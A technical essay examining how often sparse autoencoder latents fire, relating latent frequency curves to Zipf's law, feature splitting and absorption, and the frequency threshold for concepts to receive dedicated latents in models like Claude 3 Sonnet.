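Most latents do not stand for a single word, which makes it hard to match latents one-to-one with words. The team had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, label every latent, then checked 500 of the labels by hand. They agreed with all 500, although people are more likely to agree with a label they are shown than to choose the same one blind. A third of the latents were lexical, like one that fires on "bridge" in any context. About a tenth stood for a narrow idea that can be worded in several ways, such as buying. The rest stood for broad topics. One of these fires on "prehistoric times", "archaeological park" and "ancient Egyptians", so its frequency should not be expected to match that of any single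 word.

The team also ran the method on BERT, a general language model without retrieval training. Its average search score was 0.245, against 0.474 to 0.526 for the retrieval models. They don't plot the frequency curve for BERT's latents. If it looked just as Zipfian, a Zipfian curve would be little evidence that the latents had captured anything useful.

### Latents for single tokens

Many latents in language-model autoencoders also seem to represent tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, studied res-jb, a public set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small. They estimated that 35% to 45% of its latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs.

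They attribute this to an imbalance in the training data. A language model's activation at a given token depends heavily on that token and the one or two before it, even in deep layers, and some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others. An autoencoder that minimises average error therefore reduces that error most by representing the common sequences well. Their measurements fit this explanation, since tokens that are more frequent in OpenWebText have lower reconstruction error and take fewer latents to represent. They suggest that the most common tokens get a latent each, while less common tokens share one with others of similar meaning.

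Even so, these latents may have little influence on the part of the curve that researchers usually fit. Res-jb has 24,576 latents per layer. If 40% of them each fired on a different token and nothing else, their frequencies would add up to at most 1, so they would average at most about 1 in 9,800. With an L0 of 50, the other 60% would fire on 0.33% of tokens on average, or about 33 times as often. Most of the token latents would then be at the rare end of the curve. This calculation is simplified, since in real autoencoders several latents can fire for one token, and a latent that responds to a token may also respond to other things.

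Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, found far fewer latents of this kind in the same autoencoders, only 364 across all 12 layers, with 91% of them in the first. Much of the gap comes from the definitions. Dooms and Wilhelm gave the model each token alone and looked at which latents responded. Cho and colleagues required one word to dominate a latent's strongest activations and excluded fragments of words. Without the rule about fragments, their count rises to 4,227.

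Cho and colleagues then examined the frequency of tokens that have their own latents. They found that 66.5% of these latents stand for tokens between frequency ranks 1,000 and 10,000, compared with 26.7% of other latents. If latents were allocated in proportion to token frequency, and tokens followed Zipf's law exactly, only about 20% would fall in that band. The team's statistical test rejects both proportional allocation and an even spread over the vocabulary.

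The published shares do not imply that common tokens are less likely to get a latent, because the band from rank 1,000 to 10,000 holds nine times as many tokens as the top 1,000. The shares also do not show how the remaining third of single-token latents divides between very common and very rare tokens. If that third all belonged to the top 1,000, a token there would be about 4.5 times as likely to have a single-token latent as a token in the middle band.

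Neither study plots a latent's firing frequency against the count of the token it stands for. Cho and colleagues use token ranks, and Dooms and Wilhelm use reconstruction error.

### When a correct latent has a different frequency from its concept

Such a plot would not give a perfect line even if every latent represented exactly one concept, because a latent's frequency measures how many tokens it fires on. A concept may span many tokens, or other latents may fire on the same tokens.

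Suppose a text mentions a chemical element once every 100,000 tokens, and the latent for it fires on all 20 tokens of the discussion around each mention. The latent then has a frequency of 1 in 5,000, which is 20 times the frequency of the name. If this ratio is the same for every latent, the curve moves up and its slope stays the same. The slope changes if the ratio depends on frequency. For example, if a concept that is a thousand times rarer comes with a discussion four times as long, concepts with s = 1 will produce latents with s = 0.8.

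Feature splitting makes latents fire less often than the concept they represent. If a concept that occurs on 1 token in 10,000 is divided evenly among ten latents, each fires on 1 token in 100,000. Dooms and Wilhelm measured splitting in a series of autoencoders of increasing width, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They counted how many individual tokens strongly activate each latent. The smallest autoencoders had no room for latents dedicated to individual tokens or small sets of them. In medium-sized autoencoders the typical latent covered several tokens, and in the largest it covered specific tokens.

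*Llama Scope* (2024) is a collection of autoencoders for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Its TopK autoencoders all allow 50 active latents per token, and latents in the wider ones fire less often.

One might expect splitting to wreck a Zipf curve, but it need not. Suppose 10,000 concepts follow Zipf's law exactly, with frequency C/r for the concept of rank r. Common concepts split more than rare ones, so let concept r divide evenly into 100/√r latents, only one of which fires at a time. The most common concept gets 100 latents, the concept at rank 100 gets 10, and the last gets one. Each latent for concept r has frequency

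$$\frac{C/r}{100/\sqrt r}=\frac{C}{100\sqrt r}.$$

Adding up the latents for concepts 1 to r gives a latent rank of R ≈ 200√r − 146. Solving for √r and substituting gives

$$f(R)\approx\frac{2C}{R+146}.$$

This is a Zipf–Mandelbrot curve with s = 1 and an offset of 146. Splitting preserves the slope but flattens the top of the curve, where the common concepts were. The roughly 20,000 latents would look Zipfian even though hardly any of the common ones match the frequency of their concepts. If the exponent were not 1, the same splitting rule would change the slope.

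Splitting might therefore explain why a curve with s = 1 fits the Gemma Scope slopes only with large offsets, about 240 for the narrower autoencoder and 670 for the wider one. Under the same square-root rule, the most common concept would have to split into about 160 and 460 latents, respectively, to produce these offsets. That seems like a lot, although I would expect more splitting in the wider autoencoder.

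Feature absorption makes general latents fire less often. In one small measured case, the Arabic-script latent from *Towards Monosemanticity* loses some instances of "al-" to another latent. It also fires on text outside the script, which partly hides the loss in its overall frequency. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of tokens, but a latent that fired on all of it and on the same other text would fire on 0.16%. Each missed "al-" lowers that figure.

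The losses can be much larger for a concept with common special cases. Suppose 1 token in 1,000 names a city, and the twenty best-known cities account for 60% of those mentions and have their own latents. If those latents absorb their mentions, the general city latent fires on 1 token in 2,500. Unlike splitting, absorption reduces the total number of firings, because one latent fires where two otherwise would, and this benefits an autoencoder trained to be sparse. Broad, frequent concepts have the most special cases, so absorption should mainly lower the upper part of the curve.

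### Heavy tails without a match to words

The main objection to deriving the latent curve from word frequencies is that a heavy tail is easy to get without them. Latents trained on images have one, even though no words are involved. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) trained autoencoders on a vision model and counted the images in which each latent fires. Across seven datasets of textures, birds, cars, food and flowers, power-law fits had an R² of 0.917 to 0.973 and a rank exponent of 1.20 to 2.32. These values don't rule out a lognormal, because latents that never fire drop out of the fit, which raises R².

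The paper concludes that visual latents are more heavy-tailed than language, while Cao and colleagues say that code, with its high exponent of 1.5, has a lighter tail than prose. Both statements are correct because "heavy-tailed" can refer to either the spread of frequencies or the share of the total made up by rare items. A higher rank exponent widens the spread and reduces that share.

Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016), in *Zipf’s Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, give a general account of how such curves arise. They define the energy of a word x as

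$$E(x)=-\ln P(x),$$

so rare words have high energy. Draw words at random from a text and look at how their energies are distributed. The chance of drawing a word with energy near E is the number of such words times the probability of each one, which is $e^{-E}$. Under Zipf's law the number of words near E grows as $e^{E}$. The two factors cancel, so every energy is equally likely. A random word from the text is as likely to come from one tenfold band of frequency as from the next. Real distributions are never perfectly flat, and for those the paper derives an exact relation between energy and rank r:

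$$\ln r(E)=E+\ln P_S(E).$$

Here $P_S(E)$ is a smoothed version of the energy distribution. If the last term were constant, the relation would be Zipf's law. The law holds approximately if the term varies little compared with the full range of energies, so the energy distribution has to be broad but doesn't have to be flat.

Most simple distributions are not broad in this sense. *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, compares the words of a short sentence with the number of heads in 100 coin flips. The energies of the words range from 3.8 for "and" to 15.7 for "Zipf's", a difference of about five orders of magnitude in probability. In eight draws of the coin experiment, no energy exceeds 3.2, because almost every outcome that occurs is fairly likely.

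A broad distribution can come from mixing narrow ones. Within most parts of speech, word energies (negative log probabilities) cover a narrow range and the words don't follow Zipf's law. But average energy differs so much between parts of speech that the mixture covers a broad range and does follow the law. For example, conjunctions are few and common, while nouns are many and individually rare. Part of speech is the hidden variable here, and Aitchison and colleagues found that differences between parts of speech account for 58% of the variance in energy. Verbs are an exception and cover a broad range by themselves, perhaps because they include words as different in function as "is" and "gather".

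The remaining 42% lies within parts of speech. In *Unzipping Zipf's law*, Lestrade (2017) built a computational model of language and found that word classes of different sizes did not produce Zipf's law on their own. Zipf's law also required differences in meaning, with words specific enough to pick something out and general enough to reuse. So parts of speech probably explain only part of Zipf's law, even for words.

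The argument also applies to latents. If we pick one firing at random from a large sample, the chance that it belongs to latent i is $p_i/L_0$, and these chances add up to 1, as word probabilities do. Latents also come in kinds with very different typical frequencies. GPT-2's position latents fire on 35% to 40% of tokens, while a latent for one surname might fire on one in a million. With enough kinds mixed together, the curve can be close to Zipf's law, even if no latent has the same frequency as any word.

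But this dismissal of the text seems too strong to me, because the typical frequency of each kind still depends on what the text contains.

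## Looking up concepts by their count in the training text

Two curves can have the same shape by accident, so a more direct test is to take one concept at a time, count how often it occurs in text, and check whether the autoencoder has a latent for it. Templeton and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Sonnet in the "Feature Completeness" section of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Their result is the main evidence that a concept must reach some minimum frequency before it gets a dedicated latent, meaning one that mainly represents that concept.

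### The lookup

The team followed the same procedure for every concept:

1. Give Sonnet a prompt that names the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and record which latents fire on the last token.
2. Take the five latents with the highest values and have Sonnet write an explanation of what each one fires on.
3. Have a human rater judge whether any explanation specifically gives the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important part of the latent.

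The rater had to be strict about wording. An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, while one that said "especially" Feynman would barely pass, though most cases were clearer. But a latent for part of a concept also counted, which matters because of feature splitting. The smallest autoencoder had one San Francisco latent, the next had two and the largest had eleven, and any of the eleven would count.

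The team chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They picked concepts that a single word names almost unambiguously and that cover a wide range of frequencies. To measure frequency, they counted how often the name appeared with a space on either side in a proxy for the autoencoders' training data.

Templeton and colleagues ran the lookup on all three autoencoders they had trained on Sonnet's middle layer. The last column of the table gives 1/N, where N is the number of alive latents, in mentions per billion tokens.

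| Latents | Dead | Alive (N) | 1/N, per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.03 million | 970 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 370 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 83 |

### Where the threshold falls

Elements that appear often in the text almost always had a latent, while those that appear rarely or not at all had none. The other categories behaved similarly, and larger autoencoders had latents for rarer concepts. The share of concepts with a latent rises along an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic frequency axis, and the frequency threshold is the point where this share reaches 50%. In each of the three autoencoders, the threshold was about the same for all four categories and slightly below 1/N.

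In the largest autoencoder, a frequency of 1/N means one mention every 12 million tokens. A 100,000-word novel has roughly 130,000 tokens, so a concept at that frequency appears about once in every 90 novels. For the smallest autoencoder, it is about once in every eight novels.

The team then multiplied each concept's frequency f by N. On this axis the three curves approximately overlap, so a single S-shaped function g describes all of them:

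$$P(\text{dedicated latent}) \approx g(fN),$$

and g reaches 1/2 slightly below fN = 1. Take an element that appears 370 times per billion tokens. Its fN is 0.4 in the smallest autoencoder, 1 in the middle one and 4.4 in the largest. The element will probably have no latent in the smallest, a slightly better than even chance in the middle one, and probably a latent in the largest.

Counting all latents instead of only the alive ones would stop the curves from overlapping. From the smallest autoencoder to the largest, the total number of latents grows 32-fold but the number of alive ones grows only 11-fold, so the largest autoencoder's curve would be off by a factor of almost three.

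If the rule continues to hold, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs an autoencoder with about a billion alive latents. Templeton and colleagues add that the training data would have to grow in proportion to the number of alive latents, assuming that an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, and that training compute scales with the number of latents times the number of training steps. Going from 12 million to a billion alive latents would multiply both by 83, and compute by about 7,000, if the share of dead latents stayed the same. This fits their view that they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet. In a footnote they speculate that Zipf's law may explain the relationship.

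### Errors that shift the threshold

The study claims that the threshold is near 1/N and that it falls in inverse proportion to N. Many possible errors affect only the first claim. For example, if the search undercounts every concept by the same factor, all three curves move sideways together and still overlap.

The string search probably undercounts. It misses names followed by punctuation, such as "copper," and "copper.", as well as plurals and possessives. If 40% of mentions go uncounted, the true threshold is 1.7 times the measured one, which could be enough to move it from slightly below 1/N to above it. The undercount may be larger for cities than for foods, since a comma often follows a city's name. The search also finds only one spelling, whereas many of Sonnet's latents respond to the same concept in several languages. It can overcount too. Templeton and colleagues give the example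 of "lead", where the search also finds the verb. An element like that looks common, and if it has no latent, it lowers the upper part of the curve.

Counts of the rarest concepts are less reliable when the proxy corpus is small. In a sample of 100 million tokens, a concept mentioned 83 times per billion tokens would appear about eight times, with a random error of about a third.

Looking at only the top five latents per concept can miss a dedicated latent, since up to 300 latents fire on an average token and one that ranks sixth goes uncounted. The prompt also includes the concept's category, such as "physicist" for Feynman, and latents for the category can take some of the five places. Names like "praseodymium" probably break into several tokens, and a latent for the element might fire most strongly on a token other than the last. Long names tend to be rare, so missing their latents would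 make the curve fall off faster at the rare end than it should.

The verdicts come from one person, Hoagy Cunningham, whom the paper's list of contributions credits with running the analysis, including the labelling. Without a second rater, we can't tell how often two people would agree. Cunningham presumably also knew that hydrogen is more common than hafnium, which could have influenced close calls. Still, a lenient or strict rater would most likely shift all three curves in the same direction.

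The choice of single, unambiguous words is a more serious limitation. It makes counting possible, but it also selects the concepts that are most like tokens. A latent that fires on the word "copper" without representing the metal would pass the test. Bricken and colleagues found that autoencoders produce such latents even for a transformer with randomised weights. The study doesn't run the same lookup on a randomised model, which would show how much of the curve comes from words alone. The paper does report many latents in Sonnet that respond to a concept in several languages and in images, so word latents probably don't explain the whole curve. The threshold also gives little information about abstract concepts such as deception or sarcasm, which a string search can't count.

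### Errors that could affect the scaling

The evidence that the threshold scales as 1/N comes from three autoencoders, all trained on one layer of one model, whose numbers of alive features differ by up to a factor of 11.

The alive count is least reliable in the largest autoencoder, because its rarest live latents may not fire in the 10-million-token sample that the team used to identify dead ones. A latent that fires only on mentions of a concept appearing 83 times per billion tokens has a 44% chance of not firing in that sample. The test therefore labels many of the latents closest to the threshold as dead. If more than 12 million latents are alive, 1/N is lower than 83 per billion, and if all 34 million are alive, it is about 30 per billion. Most of the latents labeled dead probably are dead, so the error is likely much smaller than that. The problem hardly arises in the smallest autoencoder,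 where a concept at the threshold would appear about ten times in the sample.

A second problem is that the latents an autoencoder learns depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. Some latents, which they call orphans, had no counterpart in any of the other autoencoders. The share of orphans fell as more autoencoders were compared, but a power law with a constant added fit this decline significantly better than one without. So some orphans would probably remain however many autoencoders were compared.

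Templeton and colleagues had one autoencoder of each width, so a 50% chance of finding a latent for concepts at a given frequency could mean that half of those concepts can't get one, or that each gets one in half of all training runs. If the second is closer to the truth, the S-shaped curve reflects random variation between training runs as well as concept frequency. Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training makes autoencoders with different seeds more alike. The wider autoencoders in the Sonnet study may also have trained on more data, in which case width alone doesn't explain why they found rarer concepts.

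The similarity across categories is also only roughly established. If 100 to 200 concepts are spread evenly over five powers of ten in frequency, each tenfold band holds 20 to 40. Near the 50% point, a share estimated from 30 concepts has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so only large differences between cities and foods would show up.

### A concept without a latent

Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, and for many areas it can name dozens of individual streets. In the largest autoencoder, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs (about 19 of 32). They took this as a sign that Sonnet has many more features than they had extracted, and that larger autoencoders might find them.

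A caveat in the paper weakens this inference. A concept without a dedicated latent can still be present in the reconstructed activation, because several latents together may specify it. The paper's example is New York City, which latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify. Similarly, latents for noble gases and radioactivity would almost be enough to identify radon. An autoencoder might represent Lewisham through latents for London, the south-east and local government, without losing anything the model uses.

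Even if Sonnet represents Lewisham as a combination of features, a wider autoencoder could still learn a Lewisham latent, because sparsity training rewards replacing three active latents with one. A new latent therefore doesn't prove that the model has a matching feature. One could test whether a simple classifier can identify the borough from the reconstruction of an autoencoder that lacks the latent. If it can, the autoencoder preserves the information without a dedicated latent; otherwise, the information has been lost.

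A latent dedicated to a concept may not fire on much of the text about it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), a set of informal research notes, reports a test of latents that *Scaling Monosemanticity* had presented as examples. Turner, Jermyn and Batson had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens, about 20 million tokens in total, for their relevance to each of four concepts. Too few snippets were relevant to the Golden Gate Bridge. There were enough for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions, but the latents named after these concepts mostly did not fire on the highly relevant snippets. One passage about nerve fibres failing to regrow through scar tissue scored 10 out of 10 for relevance, but the brain sciences latent did not fire on any of its tokens.

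Other latents filled some of the gaps. One fires near the word "brain" in contexts where the brain sciences latent often doesn't. A latent for the history of tourist attractions fired on every snippet with a relevance of 9 or more. But Turner and colleagues could not account for all the clear instances of a concept by combining latents.

The completeness study's yes-or-no results leave out these details. A "yes" means that a suitable latent fired on one short prompt that named the concept outright, which is the easiest case. The study's frequency threshold is based on that case, so a concept probably has to be more common than the threshold before an autoencoder covers most mentions of it.

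### Open models

Nobody seems to have published a replication on an open language model. The Pythia models are obvious candidates because their training text, the Pile, is public, so researchers could count concepts in it directly instead of using a proxy. Paulo and Belrose trained their autoencoders on 8 billion tokens of the Pile. With 32,768 latents, all alive, 1/N is 1 in 33,000 tokens, or about four mentions per novel. Most chemical elements are far rarer, so a replication would need more common concepts or much wider autoencoders.

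The widest Gemma Scope autoencoders have about a million latents. If almost all of these are alive, the threshold would be near 950 mentions per billion tokens. Many cities and animals are mentioned at least that often, but Google has not released Gemma's training text, so the counts would again come from a proxy. The autoencoder that OpenAI trained on GPT-4 has about 15 million alive latents, slightly more than Anthropic's largest, but OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training text either.

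The closest thing to a replication is Cho and colleagues' study of single-token latents in GPT-2 small, described above. With 24,576 latents per layer and the exponent of 0.94 measured on OpenWebText, a token with a frequency of 1/N is roughly the 2,500th most common. Two thirds of their single-token latents are for tokens ranked 1,000 to 10,000, a band that includes this point and extends to tokens almost four times rarer. This is compatible with a soft threshold near 1/N, but the check is loose because the published shares don't show how the latents are spread within the band. Most of the single-token latents were also in the first layer, while Anthropic used the middle layer.

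### A rare attribute in bird photographs

Image datasets with human labels avoid the problem of string counts, because people have marked which pictures show which attribute. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used one with 312 bird attributes, such as bill shape and the colour of particular body parts. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two vision models. For each attribute, they searched for the latent, or combination of up to three latents, whose firing best matched the human labels.

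A TopK autoencoder with 256 latents had no good match for one attribute, purple underparts. None of the four images that most strongly activated the matched latents showed a bird with purple underparts. All four images were correct for cone-shaped bills and for brown upperparts, using the same autoencoder and method. Very few of the photographs show purple underparts, and Klotz and colleagues think this gives the autoencoder too little signal to learn a dedicated latent.

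Klotz and colleagues attribute this one example to rarity, but they did not measure whether rarity was the cause. An autoencoder with 256 latents can't give each of 312 attributes its own latent. With 32 latents active per image, the average latent fires on one image in eight, far more often than purple underparts occur. The dataset would allow a proper measurement of the frequency threshold, since it has hundreds of attributes with known frequencies and the team trained six widths in four designs, but they did not plot match quality against attribute frequency.

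Two of their other results support the caveat about the Sonnet study that a missing latent does not mean the model lacks the information. Groups of latents matched the attributes better than single latents did. Simple classifiers trained directly on the vision models' outputs also beat every autoencoder, which means that the outputs contain attribute information that neither single latents nor small groups capture.

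The effect of width was less consistent than in Sonnet. On the bird photographs, the match for two of the four designs was best at 512 and 256 latents and declined in wider autoencoders. Their reconstruction error on unseen images also rose with width, which the team interprets as overfitting to a small dataset. Adding latents may help cover rarer concepts only if the training data also grow.

### Rare features as dark matter

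"The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", an essay by Chris Olah in the same July 2024 notes, builds on the borough result to make a broader argument about what autoencoders miss. The largest Sonnet autoencoder has latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, the model should have at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. Olah makes the same point about people. Claude has information about Olah himself, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, but the autoencoder is nowhere near having a latent for him. He also suspects that networks may contain large numbers of features for memorised passages of text.

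Features this rare could make up the vast majority of all features and still be practically impossible to observe, which is why Olah compares them to dark matter. He says it is an open question whether a much more efficient form of dictionary learning could find them.

With a hundred times the 13 million latents Olah cites, N would be 1.3 billion and 1/N a little under one mention per billion tokens. That seems plausible for a coffee shop, so the numbers are consistent with the threshold. The inference from facts to features is weaker. Claude may need only latents for two streets and a city to answer a question about an intersection. If it combines latents this way, having a hundred times as many facts as latents could be unremarkable. The number of things Claude can talk about is at best an upper limit on how many dedicated features it needs.

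Olah adds that each rare feature matters less because it is uncommon. How much rare features matter together depends on the exponent s of the frequency curve. Suppose feature frequencies follow a plain power law down to rank 1.3 billion, and an autoencoder captures the 13 million most frequent features, missing the other 99%. The missing features account for about 21% of all feature occurrences at s = 1, but only about 1% at s = 1.25. Both exponents are close to values measured on latents, so we can't tell from current measurements whether the gap is serious or negligible.

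Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) later used "dark matter" for a measurable quantity, the part of the activation that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of this error vector and more than 90% of its norm. This suggests that part of the error is systematic. Rare features could still be the source, because a linear function can pass on whole directions of the activation without separating the features in them.

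They also found that larger autoencoders mostly do poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones. According to Olah's account, widening an autoencoder should fix the contexts whose concepts had been just below the threshold, but not those whose concepts are much rarer. The repeated failures are consistent with this if most of the difficult contexts involve very rare concepts, but they are equally consistent with rarity having nothing to do with the difficulty. Counting how often the concepts in the difficult contexts appear in the training text would help to separate these explanations.

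Rare concepts are hard to capture, so *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised sparse autoencoders for interpreting them, instead of one general autoencoder wide enough to include them all.

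## Why frequent features would get latents first

If an autoencoder has too few latents to represent every feature, training should assign them to the features that reduce the loss most. Michaud and colleagues used this idea to model how autoencoders scale with width, and their model also predicts a frequency threshold. They adapted it from Brill's (2024) work on ordinary neural networks. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* considers a dataset made of separate clusters of very different sizes and derives how a network of limited capacity should allocate that capacity among them. Michaud and colleagues replaced clusters with features and capacity with latents.

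### Dividing up the latents

Suppose feature i is active on a share p_i of tokens, and n_i latents represent it. Let L_i(n_i) be the average loss that the feature causes on a token where it is active, counting both reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. Michaud and colleagues write the total loss as

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),\qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

The loss splits into one term per feature only if each latent fires for a single feature, its decoder direction stays inside that feature's subspace, and the subspaces of different features are perpendicular. The squared errors then add up by Pythagoras' theorem. The model also assumes that training finds the best division of latents among the features.

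Real autoencoders violate most of these assumptions. Features in superposition can't all be perpendicular. Feature absorption breaks the rule that a latent fires for one feature. The loss can reward this, because if one feature occurs only with another, representing the pair with a single latent lets one latent fire instead of two.

The assumption that training reaches the optimum of the loss also looks doubtful. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on synthetic data in which some features occur only alongside others. None recovered the true features, and none merged them, although merging is the optimum in the two-feature case. Every run reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with directions that were typically far from the true ones and roughly ten times too many active latents. The runs covered only ten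 of the 165 planned settings, but they are a reason to treat the allocation model as a description of the optimum, which a trained autoencoder may not reach.

### Features that are on or off

The simplest kind of feature has one direction and a size of 1 whenever it is present. Without a latent, it adds 1 to the squared error on each token where it occurs. With a latent, a sparsity penalty of λ replaces that error, ignoring the slight shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. If feature i occurs on a fraction p_i of tokens, its latent therefore lowers the average loss per token by p_i(1 − λ). A second latent for the same feature doesn't lower the loss further, so N latents are best used on the N most frequent features, one each.

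If the frequencies follow a power law, p_i = C·i^(−s) with s above 1, the loss that a wider autoencoder could still remove is

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i>N} C\,i^{-s}\;\approx\;\frac{(1-\lambda)\,C}{s-1}\,N^{-(s-1)}.$$

So this part of the loss falls as a power of N. At s = 1.25, doubling the number of latents removes about 16% of it. At s = 1 the sum grows without limit, so the number of features M has to be finite. The remaining loss is then proportional to ln(M/N), which is not a power of N.

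Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error in their GPT-4 autoencoders followed power laws, but they had to add a constant floor that no width removes. If the activations contained only on-off features, the error would reach zero once every feature had a latent, so the floor must come from something else in them.

### Where the model puts the threshold

The rarest feature to get a latent is the one at rank N, with frequency

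$$p_N = C\,N^{-s}.$$

The threshold frequency, C·N^(−s), is proportional to 1/N only if s = 1. The threshold observed in Claude 3 Sonnet falls as 1/N, which gives an estimate of s ≈ 1 for features without relying on the rank-frequency curve of latents. Multiplying frequency by N turns the threshold into C·N^(1−s). The number of alive latents differs by a factor of about 11 across the three autoencoders, so the curve for the largest should shift relative to the smallest unless s = 1.

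| s | Predicted fall in the threshold | Shift on the rescaled axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 3.9-fold | 2.8-fold to the right |
| 0.74 | 5.9-fold | 1.9-fold to the right |
| 1 | 11-fold | none |
| 1.2 | 18-fold | 1.6-fold to the left |

Templeton and colleagues describe the curves as approximately overlapping. If a shift of less than a factor of two counts as approximate overlap, s lies between about 0.7 and 1.3. That range includes most of the exponents researchers have measured on latents, so the overlap is consistent with Zipf's law but also with most of the other measured exponents.

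### The constant is too large

The model does worse on the constant. Take 300 active latents per token, the upper limit that Templeton and colleagues give, and 12 million alive latents. Under a pure Zipf law the sum of 1/i over 12 million ranks is about 16.9, so the rarest latent has a frequency of

$$\frac{300}{16.9\times 12{,}000{,}000}\approx 1.5\ \text{in a million}.$$

The observed threshold is slightly below 1/N (83 in a billion), which is 18 times lower than the calculated frequency of the rarest latent. The smallest offset that keeps the top latent at or below 100% of tokens is about 22. Adding it raises the rarest latent's frequency to 1.9 in a million, which is 23 times 1/N.

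The same calculation gives 21 times 1/N for the smallest autoencoder and 18 times 1/N for the largest. The model thus predicts the right scaling with N, but the height it predicts is off by a nearly constant factor.

Part of the gap could come from the count of 300 active latents per token. To close the gap entirely, latents on the Zipf curve would have to account for only 17 of these. Many of the rest could come from a block of very frequent latents above the curve. For example, 500 latents that each fire on half of all tokens would account for 250 of the 300 and cut the gap to a factor of 3. Faint activations that represent little also raise the count. If Sonnet's autoencoders had ten times too many active latents, as in Plascencia's runs, the true features would average about 30 per token and the gap would shrink to a factor of 2.

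The comparison is between a latent's firings and mentions of its concept, and a latent can fire on many tokens per mention. Templeton and colleagues report that many of their country latents fire on descriptions of the country as well as on its name. If the average concept latent fires on 18 tokens per mention, no gap remains. Names that the string search missed could add a factor of about 1.7.

A steeper frequency curve is another candidate. With s = 1.2, and an offset that keeps the top latent at or below 100%, the rarest latent has a firing frequency of about 6/N. But this curve also produces a visible shift between the smallest and the largest autoencoder, as the table above shows.

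These corrections multiply, so several modest ones can combine into a large one. A factor of 3 from dense latents, 1.7 from missed names and 3.5 tokens per mention together give a factor of about 18. Feature splitting has the opposite effect. If several latents share one feature, the N latents cover fewer than N features, and the rarest feature covered is more common than the calculation assumes. The constant is therefore a weak test of the model, and a match would be convincing only if someone measured the firings per mention and the rank-frequency curve on the same autoencoder.

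### Too few latents or too few examples

So far the autoencoder has run out of latents. It can also run out of text. If it needs to encounter a feature m times before it learns it, and training uses T tokens, it won't learn features rarer than m/T, however wide it is. The threshold is then whichever is higher:

$$p_{\text{threshold}} \approx \max\!\left(C\,N^{-s},\ \frac{m}{T}\right).$$

Brill treats the two limits separately. In his data-limited case, a cluster contributes nothing until at least one training example falls in it, so the number of clusters a network can learn grows as the amount of data to the power 1/s. Learning N features therefore takes data proportional to N^s. This matches Templeton and colleagues' estimate that data is proportional to N only when s = 1. At s = 1.2, a hundred times as many latents would need about 250 times as much text.

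Nobody knows m for Sonnet. If it were 1,000, learning a feature that occurs 83 times per billion tokens would take 12 billion tokens.

The overlap of the three curves doesn't distinguish a limit set by width from one set by data. When data run short, the surplus latents have nothing to learn and tend to die. The number of alive latents then equals the number of features common enough to learn, which is also the frequency rank of the rarest of them. So the threshold is C·N^(−s), where N is the number of alive latents, whether width or data set it. This would also explain why the curves overlap when the frequency is multiplied by the number of alive latents but not when it is multiplied by the total number.

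Some results hint that the amount of training data mattered. The share of dead latents rose steeply with width, as a shortage of examples would cause, although Templeton and colleagues thought better training procedures might reduce it. They also found that as the compute budget grows, the optimal number of latents increases somewhat faster than the optimal number of training steps. Because they train on each token once, more steps means more data. An autoencoder scaled this way therefore gets slightly fewer tokens per latent as it grows, and if s is 1, data eventually becomes the limiting factor.

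Reconstruction loss is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has had enough training data. With 12 million latents on a Zipf curve, the rarest half account for only about 4% of all firings, so an autoencoder can learn most of them badly with little effect on its reconstruction error. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied the number of training activations and measured both performance, including reconstruction, and whether the same features reappeared under one-to-one matching. Features became more reproducible as the data grew, but good reconstruction did not guarantee reproducible features, and the amount of data needed depended on whether the goal was performance or reproducibility.

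Telling whether width or data sets the limit would require training one series of autoencoders with different widths on the same text, and another series with the same width on different amounts of text. The threshold would move in the first series if width is the limit, and in the second if data is.

### Rare but strong features

A feature's frequency is only half of what it contributes to the loss. If an on-off feature has size a instead of 1, leaving it out costs a² per occurrence, and a latent for it saves

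$$p\,(a^2-\lambda).$$

With λ = 0.5, giving a latent to a feature of size 4 that occurs on 1 token in 10,000 reduces the loss about three times as much as giving one to a feature of size 1 that occurs on 1 token in 1,000, so the rarer feature gets its latent first. When λ is small, features get latents in decreasing order of p·a², their frequency times their squared size, which Gao and colleagues call importance.

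The L1 penalty that Templeton and colleagues used shrinks the latent's value by λ/2, so the saving becomes p(a − λ/2)² for features whose size a is above λ/2. They set λ to 5, in units where the average squared length of an activation vector equals its number of dimensions. Under the model's assumptions, a feature smaller than 2.5 in those units would get no latent, however often it occurred.

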